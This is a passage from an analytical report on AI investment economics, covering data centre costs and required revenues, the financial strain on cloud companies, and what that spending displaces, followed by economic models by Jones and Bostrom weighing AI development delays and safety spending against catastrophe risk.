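| US AI investment in 2026, $581 billion | 18 times | 4 times | 1.8% | 4.5 times |

One data centre site in Texas has cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation, but a much smaller share of US GDP because the economy is far larger than it was in the 1940s. Stargate's headline figure is 15 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, yet spending it evenly over four years would take about the same share of US GDP each year as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year. Total cost is the better measure of how much a project could buy, while share of GDP better reflects how much a country is giving up.

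The comparison also depends on what counts as AGI spending. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one goal and one customer, the US government, while AI investment also pays for advertising systems, chatbots and ordinary cloud services. Frontier R&D is a closer match. The central estimate for compute at five leading labs, $85 billion in 2026, is about 0.27% of US GDP, or two-thirds of the Manhattan and Apollo peaks. Including spending on research staff would narrow the gap. Relative to the economy, spending on frontier research is roughly on the scale of those programmes, while all US AI investment is four or five times larger.

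Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo fell quickly after its peak, but AI spending is still rising, so a comparison based on 2026 may understate how far AI spending will eventually exceed spending on those projects.

### Public and international projects

Some researchers and officials want governments to build AGI themselves, or to take control of the companies that do. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

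A Manhattan Project for AGI could mean very different budgets. Matching the original project's average yearly cost, adjusted for inflation, would take about $7 billion a year, far less than OpenAI alone spends on compute. Matching its peak share of GDP would take $128 billion in one year, about 50% more than the central estimate of R&D compute spending at all five leading labs.

Belfield (2024) proposes a more detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and leading AI companies would share the cost of frontier training in a public-private partnership. It would start with a pilot project, buy more chips if the pilot succeeded and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could need a 5-gigawatt data centre and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions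 of dollars. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost about $205 billion, which supports Belfield's estimate. Spread over five years, that would be $41 billion a year, or 0.03% of world GDP.

Belfield's main comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and allies helped fund. He puts its initial R&D cost at $400 billion, but this is close to the usual estimate for developing and buying the whole fleet, so it is a poor guide to the cost of R&D alone. He also cites reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. At $1.15 to the euro, this would be $16–23 billion a year, or less than 0.02% of world GDP. A project on Belfield's scale would also need money from other governments or companies.

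Early budgets for public projects can also be far too low. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, and the final cost was $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for overruns and delays.

A public project wouldn't necessarily increase total AI spending. If it took over private training runs, as Belfield proposes, much of its budget would replace money that companies were already planning to spend. A public project could also make it easier to slow development. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project have a board with legal authority over the training of new models, and checkpoints where development stops until staff can show that the next stage is safe. These controls would affect the pace of development more than the size of the budget would, because a well-funded project without them could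 reach AGI sooner.

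## Financial returns and other uses of the money

AI revenue is growing quickly, but in late 2026 it did not yet cover the cost of what companies had built. Users would have to pay roughly $460–660 billion a year to make $1 trillion of AI data centres profitable, while OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $108 billion a year. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because the two companies use only about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

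### How much revenue the spending needs

The revenue a data centre needs depends on what it cost, how long it lasts, what it costs to run and what return its owner wants:

Required yearly revenue = asset cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + running costs

Here r is the target return and n is the useful life in years. Like a mortgage payment, the first term covers the cost of the asset over its life, plus a return on the money the owner has not yet recovered. At a 10% return, $100 of chips must bring in $40 a year if they last three years, but only $23 if they last six.

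Van Nieuwerburgh's cost model implies that $1 trillion of assets consists of about $670 billion of computing equipment and $330 billion of buildings and power infrastructure. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), puts the life of buildings at about 20 years and that of power systems at 25 or more. The table uses 20 years for both. Its running costs are an assumption, scaled up from a worked example in *Hyperscaler AI Capex* in which $500 billion of assets costs $35 billion a year to run.

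| Yearly cost of $1 trillion of assets | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of computing equipment | $223 billion | $112 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings and power infrastructure | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| Return of 10% | $68 billion | $64 billion |
| Running costs | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Required revenue | $378 billion | $263 billion |

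Required revenue depends far more on how long the chips last than on the target return. Doubling chip life from three to six years lowers required revenue by $115 billion, while raising the target return from 10% to 15% in the six-year case adds $37 billion.

Most companies assume that their AI chips will have a useful life of four to six years. Lee and Greenbaum find some support for this in the rental prices of older Nvidia chips, which are high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. But those prices may only reflect the current shortage of compute. Nvidia releases a better design every year, so old chips could lose their value quickly once supply catches up with demand.

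The table shows what the owner of the data centre must earn. An AI developer that rents the compute has to charge its own customers more, because it also pays researchers and sales staff. Anthropic's compute bill was 57% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that ratio, users would have to pay about $460 billion a year in the six-year case and $660 billion in the three-year case. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, so these amounts would leave developers little or no profit.

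The best-known shortcut comes from the venture capitalist David Cahn, whose latest version is *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026). He doubles Nvidia's yearly data centre sales to include buildings and other equipment, then doubles the result again so that cloud companies and AI developers together keep a 50% margin. By this rule, the assets bought with one year of capex must bring in about $1.5 trillion of revenue over their lifetime. For $1 trillion of assets, the rule gives $2 trillion, which is $667 billion a year over three years, almost the same as the result above. Over six years it is only $333 billion a year, because Cahn makes no separate allowance for running costs or for the time investors wait for their money.

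### What AI earned in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter and more than ten times as much as a year earlier. Their combined revenue was $27 billion, or $108 billion at an annual rate.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through its cloud partners, and that its revenue would be higher if it counted all these sales in full, as Anthropic does. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), OpenAI's own figure for its annual revenue rate at the end of September was close to $50 billion, but investors had adjusted the rate to about $70 billion to make it comparable with Anthropic's.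 With the adjusted figure, the two companies' combined rate would be about $138 billion.

Even that is less than a third of the $460 billion needed in the six-year case. But OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and probably somewhat more by the autumn. A fifth of the amount needed is $92–132 billion, so they are earning roughly in proportion to the compute they use. Whether the rest of the compute pays for itself depends mostly on Google, Meta and Microsoft, which use AI to sell advertising, software and cloud services and don't report how much revenue it contributes in full.

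A fair guess for the value of the AI equipment and buildings in use in autumn 2026 is also about $1 trillion. Companies had invested about $800 billion by the end of 2025, and new chips take months to install. If investment reaches $1.8 trillion in 2027, as Goldman Sachs expects, users will have to pay another $830 billion to $1.2 trillion a year to cover the cost of that year's additions alone.

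Revenue has grown fast enough before to make such totals conceivable. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told Patel that the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, but that this could not continue forever. Sceptics have underestimated this growth. Futurism's *Cloud Burn* describes an investor's estimate that data centres built in 2025 would earn $15–20 billion a year while losing $40 billion to depreciation. OpenAI and Anthropic earned more than $20 billion in a single quarter of 2026, although they also used data centres built in other years.

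The latest data are weaker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October or November, leaving quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's projections. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

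Customers' returns are mixed too. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Savings of that size can still exceed the price of the AI service, and the figure leaves out extra sales.

### Cloud growth and order backlogs

Cloud companies have stronger results than the AI developers they serve. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Annualized, that increase is about $240 billion, close to the $263 billion a year that owners need from $1 trillion of assets in the six-year case. Some of the growth is unrelated to AI, but the figure excludes the AI that Google and Meta run for their own products.

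AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, up 55%, and Google Cloud's more than tripled to $11.1 billion. Depreciation on new equipment will cut into these profits. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. If servers last six years and buildings 20, a year of capex at that rate will eventually add about $6.5 billion to quarterly depreciation, or 16% of Alphabet's current quarterly operating profit. If servers last only three years, it would add $12 billion.

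Some cloud revenue also comes from money that investors put into AI developers. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and that close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI's customers paid. Microsoft does earn this revenue, but it will last only if OpenAI's sales catch up with its costs or investors keep covering the gap.

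The same weakness affects order backlogs, the future revenue a company expects under signed contracts. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the industry's signed compute contracts at face value, including options up to their maximum. OpenAI and Anthropic's $1.4 trillion share equals 13 years of their revenue at the third-quarter rate. The backlogs therefore show that cloud companies have willing buyers, but give little assurance that the buyers can pay.

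Anthropic's contracts are the firmest. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, though payments begin only as the companies deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Nolan puts Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*). OpenAI has not disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contracts.

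### Signs of financial strain

The largest companies can no longer pay for all of their AI investment from their own earnings. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter and minus $9.1 billion in the third. The company had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. Rijo reports that in the third quarter Alphabet issued another $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds, and bought back no stock.

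Part of this shortfall is due to timing. Inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items used up $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash in the quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion positive. Free cash flow over the previous twelve months was still positive at $19.7 billion, though 73% lower than a year earlier. But according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet's commitments now total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, so it may need outside money for some time.

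The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that hyperscalers sold an average of $20 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025. He expects them to sell $159 billion in 2026, which is about a fifth of the four largest companies' capex. He also expects five hyperscalers to spend 90% of their operating cash flow on AI data centres in 2026, up from a past average of 40%. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that their total capex will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time.

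Some of the debt does not appear on hyperscalers' balance sheets. For example, investors might set up a separate company with $2 billion of their own money and $8 billion of loans. It builds a data centre and leases it to a hyperscaler, whose accounts don't show the $8 billion as debt. But the lenders depend on the hyperscaler's rent, and if the lease ends early, they own a building full of ageing chips. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements can increase borrowing against the data centres even while the hyperscalers' own debt looks low. Hyperscalers have signed data centre leases worth about $662 billion, according to a Moody's estimate quoted in anomalyinvestments' *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*.

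Smaller cloud companies also rely on very few customers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that one customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, and one provided 33% at its competitor Nebius. If CoreWeave lost that customer and its costs stayed the same, it would need 43% more revenue from its other customers to replace what it lost.

OpenAI has larger operating losses than Anthropic. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, although its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. Anthropic was profitable on its own adjusted measure, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges.

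### What AI investment displaces

AI investment displaces something else only if it uses workers, materials or savings that others would have used. In the fourth quarter of 2025, US investment in computer and communications equipment rose 61% while investment in other equipment fell 17%, according to *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026). Crowding-out could explain the fall, but so could high interest rates, tariffs or weak demand. The Goldman Sachs finding that companies cut other technology budgets to pay for AI is stronger evidence, because the same companies made both changes.

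Memory chips are a clearer case. Factories need years to expand, so when AI companies buy more memory, makers of phones and ordinary computers pay higher prices or get less. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion capital spending budget, or 13%, to higher component prices, mainly for memory, according to anomalyinvestments. If the same share applied to all AI investment, about $130 billion would go on higher prices rather than extra equipment. Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to fall as manufacturers add capacity, so this displacement should be temporary.

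Data centres can raise electricity prices for households, because both buy from the same grid. PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., and pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. That price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres. Part of that money is only a transfer from customers to power plant owners. Data centres displace other uses of electricity when a factory uses less as a result or a utility delays connecting another customer.

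Specialised workers are also scarce. Lee and Greenbaum list labour among the bottlenecks, along with transformers and turbines. While electricians are working on a data centre, they aren't available to work on a hospital or a wind farm. Some developers build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which uses more labour and equipment.

Much of the money, however, would not have financed other construction. Alphabet was buying back shares a year ago, so some of its capex replaces payments to shareholders. Those shareholders might have used the money to buy other shares, leaving the number of new factories unchanged. Another large part of the money goes to supplier profits, which mostly use up no labour or materials. Lee and Greenbaum assume that Nvidia receives three-quarters of computing spending and put its gross margin at about 75%. On these figures, up to $375 billion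 of the $1 trillion is Nvidia's gross profit.

### Comparing AI investment with other uses

AI investment in 2026 is about half of world investment in clean energy, but more than five times development aid and hundreds or thousands of times spending on AI safety research. All shares below are of 2026 world GDP.

| Use | Yearly spending | Share of world GDP | AI investment as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
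| AI investment, 2026 | about $1 trillion | 0.78% | – |
| Clean energy investment, 2025 | $2.2 trillion | 1.7% | 0.5 |
| Publicly funded research | $510–640 billion | 0.4–0.5% | 1.6–2 |
| Development aid, 2025 | $176–193 billion | 0.14–0.15% | 5–6 |
| AI safety research, including lab compute | about $5 billion | 0.004% | 200 |
| AI safety research, counted by staff | $0.3–1.1 billion | below 0.001% | 900–3,000 |

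The clean energy figure comes from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Investment 2025* and includes grids, nuclear power and energy efficiency. The aid figure is the $212 billion that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reported for 2024, reduced by the 9–17% fall it projected for 2025. The research figure is a rough estimate based on the assumptions that the world spends 2% of GDP on R&D and that governments fund a fifth to a quarter of it.

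AI safety spending is the hardest to measure because companies do not report it separately, but it can be estimated from the number of people working in the field. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, including policy staff and safety teams at AI companies. If each costs $300,000 to $1 million a year with overheads, the total is $0.3–1.1 billion. The field has probably grown since then.

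A wider count of safety spending includes the compute that labs use for safety experiments. If these experiments use 5% of the $85 billion that five leading labs spend on R&D compute, they add about $4 billion. The assumed 5% excludes ordinary product work, and each additional percentage point adds $850 million. Two honest estimates of the ratio of AI investment to safety research can therefore differ more than tenfold.

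Moving 1% of AI investment, or $10 billion, into safety research would add twice the wider estimate of current safety spending. The same amount would increase development aid by only about 5%. Safety research could not absorb that much at once, because there are few experienced researchers to hire, and some of the money might go into higher pay.

### Why cutting capex would not move the money

If Alphabet spent $10 billion less on servers, it could sell fewer shares, repay debt or resume buybacks. Investors would then put most of the money into other companies. Some of it might go to clean energy projects, but only if they offered a better return than the alternatives.

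A cut in AI spending could bring a government more tax at first. American companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, so cancelling $10 billion of servers would raise that year's taxable profit by $10 billion and the federal tax bill by up to $2.1 billion. But the company would also lose the servers' future profits, and the government would lose the tax on them.

Deliberately redirecting money to other uses requires a tax, a rule or a donor. A 1% tax on AI investment in the United States would raise about $5.8 billion a year if companies did not move or cut their projects. That is slightly more than the wider estimate of world spending on AI safety. If a rule instead required labs to use 10% of their R&D compute for safety, the five leading labs would devote $8.5 billion a year to it.

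Donors can act without legislation. Anthropic's $2 billion third-quarter charge for matching employees' donations exceeds the estimate, based on staff numbers, of yearly spending across the entire AI safety field, though employees can also give to other causes. Such donations depend on the value of AI companies, so a slowdown that lowered share prices could shrink the largest new source of money for safety research.

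### Asset prices and growth in a slowdown

A slowdown would probably lower share prices before it had much effect on the wider economy, because investors pay now for profits they expect much later. If all future AI profits arrived one year late, investors who want a 10% annual return would value them about 9% less. The fall could be larger if investors took the delay as a sign of further limits.

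Recent share price movements show how sensitive AI suppliers are to news about revenue. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $50 billion, below the $70 billion investors had expected. CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% that day, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The gap came from how investors had counted revenue, not from lost customers. Later that month Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a day, although slower growth in its search business was one of the causes (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

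People spend less when share prices fall, even though the chips and buildings are still there. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted by Edwards, thinks gains in technology shares have supported spending by wealthier Americans. If households cut spending by three cents for every dollar they lose, a $10 trillion fall in share prices would lower consumption by $300 billion, or 0.9% of US GDP. That would exceed the 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of growth the United States would lose directly if AI investment stayed flat in 2027. A $1 trillion fall would lower consumption by 0.09% of GDP.

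Slowing development might make AI developers more profitable at first. Halving R&D compute would save OpenAI about $3 billion a quarter, and would have reduced its third-quarter adjusted loss to roughly $8 billion. The same cut at Anthropic would save about $2.3 billion and turn its $567 million operating loss into a profit. But a company that slowed alone could later lose customers to competitors with better models.

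These savings also depend on the contracts. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft during a pause, though AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end those deals if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach. Anthropic could move the compute from training to serving customers, but if every developer did this at once, the price of AI services would fall. If developers could not pay, cloud companies and their lenders would bear more of the loss. A pause would therefore cost companies less if it were announced before they sign the next round of contracts.

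## Economic models of delay and safety spending

Slower AI development means delaying or giving up some of AI's benefits in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe. Economists compare the two by measuring both in one unit, such as dollars, years of life, or utility (a general measure of wellbeing). Most of the models below take the probability of catastrophe as an input and calculate what a society should do if that probability is right. None of them estimates the probability itself.

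### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it.

Whether society should start using the AI depends on how much people value being alive compared with what they consume. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1% yearly risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from the AI, so society should start using it. If the yearly risk were 2%, the equivalent loss would be 12% and society should never start.

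As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and at some point the risk stops being worthwhile. Society should stop when:

Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio on the left has to rise from six to ten. How long this takes depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion, in a standard formula for utility:

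u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Here c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, economists replace the second term with the logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
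|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Society should adopt AI if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × wellbeing with AI > wellbeing without AI

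The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. "Unlimited consumption" is an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In slides from July 2025, Jones gives the limit as "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, but the working paper supports that figure only when γ is 3.

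Medicine matters so much because extra consumption adds little once wellbeing is near its ceiling, while a longer life adds more years near that level. Deaths from cancer and from AI also count equally, so a large cut in ordinary mortality can offset a large risk of extinction.

Disagreements about growth affect how much risk is acceptable less than they might seem to. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. With a γ of 2, raising growth from 2% to 3% would justify a risk of 1.5%, and even unlimited consumption would justify only 7.1%. Halving mortality would raise the acceptable risk by more than 20 percentage points. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a different model, in which the risk can grow as people consume more, and also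 find that when γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. With unlimited consumption and a γ of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical progress, because people place more value on the future that extinction would destroy. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because longer lives in the distant future count for more.

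The main weakness of both models is that they don't allow society to wait for AI to become safer. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk and that delay might then be the best choice. His limits apply most directly once waiting longer would no longer make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extends the simple model to address this weakness.

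Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover. One commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* argues that the paper "massively overvalues options that risk extinction" for this kind of reason.

### What safety is worth paying for

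In a later paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This value is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not on the worth of a particular person's life. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

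Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI:

1% risk of death × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP per person.

People would pay this much only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones therefore splits the risk into a part that no spending can remove and a part that shrinks as spending rises:

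Remaining risk = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × e^(−effectiveness × spending)

In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years and half of it is avoidable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the starting risk cuts the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP. If only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, the best level of spending is 5.9% of GDP.

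Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that one year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, ξ × T × WTP = 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If safety work were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. In the full model, which this formula approximates, spending becomes worthwhile at a starting risk of about 0.24%.

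Because nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones. The starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, the avoidable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These results count only people alive today. Including future generations equal in size to the present population raises the average to 18.4%.

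One per cent of US GDP is about $320 billion a year, more than 60 times the wider estimate of global spending on AI safety research.

Jones's case is weakest on the effectiveness of safety spending. He assumes the range for ξ rather than measuring it, and his slides list effectiveness as an open question. The 8.1% average also depends on giving very effective and nearly useless spending equal weight. The simulations therefore support research into what safety spending can achieve more strongly than they support any particular budget.

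Society can also gain safety by giving up output. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Slower AI development would have a similar cost. If it reduced US GDP per person by 1% a year for ten years, the total loss would be $8,500 a person. At $10 million per life, this would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. This break-even figure leaves out the people who would die while waiting for better medicine.

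### Why Bostrom favours a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. His analysis centres on the about 170,000 people who die every day, or 62 million a year, because superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them.

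The simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. The limit is so high because remaining life expectancy would be 35 times as long with superintelligence as without it. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

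The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. When Bostrom instead discounts later years by 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they count for very little.

A more realistic version lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. About 2.5% of people die during a one-year wait, before they can benefit. If the risk starts at 20%, the delay therefore raises expected lifespan only if the risk falls to about 18%. A 5% risk would have to fall by almost half, to 2.7%, because there is much less risk to remove.

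Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + ρ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls, ρ is the discount rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives the best wait in years, with the result for a 3% discount rate in brackets.

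| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (29) | 14 (76) |
| 10% | 0 (0) | 0.7 (2.6) | 9.4 (11.3) | 13.8 (15.8) |
| 50% | 0.6 (0.6) | 2.6 (2.6) | 3.9 (3.9) | 4.6 (4.6) |

Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls fast, a few years are enough. If it hardly falls at all, waiting leads to more deaths with little gain in safety. In this version of the model, discounting the future lengthens the optimal wait, and lengthens it a lot when safety progress is slow. But if life after superintelligence would be far better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

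The formula assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. But Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers build a system capable of AGI, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his fuller model, safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. In many cases, the best pause starts once the system is built and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases, it is worth speeding up earlier development to reach that point sooner.

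This advice depends on a period of rapid safety progress that nobody has yet observed. If safety work on today's models were just as productive, the case for hurrying towards AGI would be much weaker. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain in its model of pacing.

In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and learn from repeated tests. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

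Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, or push development into military programmes or less careful countries. After a pause, progress could catch up dangerously fast. A temporary ban could become permanent. He considers a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a rival catches up, though he puts current leads at only a few months.

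People would also disagree about the best launch date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour a somewhat earlier date.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's paper counting only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. Häggström accepts that the paper states this restriction openly, but thinks readers will still take its results as advice.

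The best delay can be much longer if a model gives even modest weight to future generations instead of counting only people alive today. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today is about eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. One online critic proposed a test in which people give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations. They would then wait nearly 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

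In replies to readers, Bostrom said he would not endorse the focus on existing people as a complete moral view, but he defended studying it separately as one part of a broader view. He also argued that governments care far more about their current citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. Critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Policies on climate change and nuclear waste suggest that voters give future people at least some weight.

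Häggström's second objection is that the model measures years of healthy life rather than what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does allow for some risk aversion and for people's concern for relatives. He argues that the latter roughly cancels out, because grandparents might want a delay for their grandchildren while younger people might want to save their parents. His argument leaves out people who don't want the world to end, or don't want such radical change.

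The third objection is about consent. Häggström argues that developers should not take such a risk unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

Other critics questioned the outcomes Bostrom compares. Some thought that powerful people might keep the benefits for themselves, or that a failed launch could leave people worse off than dead. Others pointed out that medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, and his paper includes a case where mortality falls before launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, so the main results may overstate the harm from delay.

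Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the exact numbers and wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any specific policy. The 97% figure in particular should not guide policy, because the calculation behind it assumes that waiting is not an option, values distant years as much as near ones, and ignores future generations.

### GATE, a growth model without catastrophe

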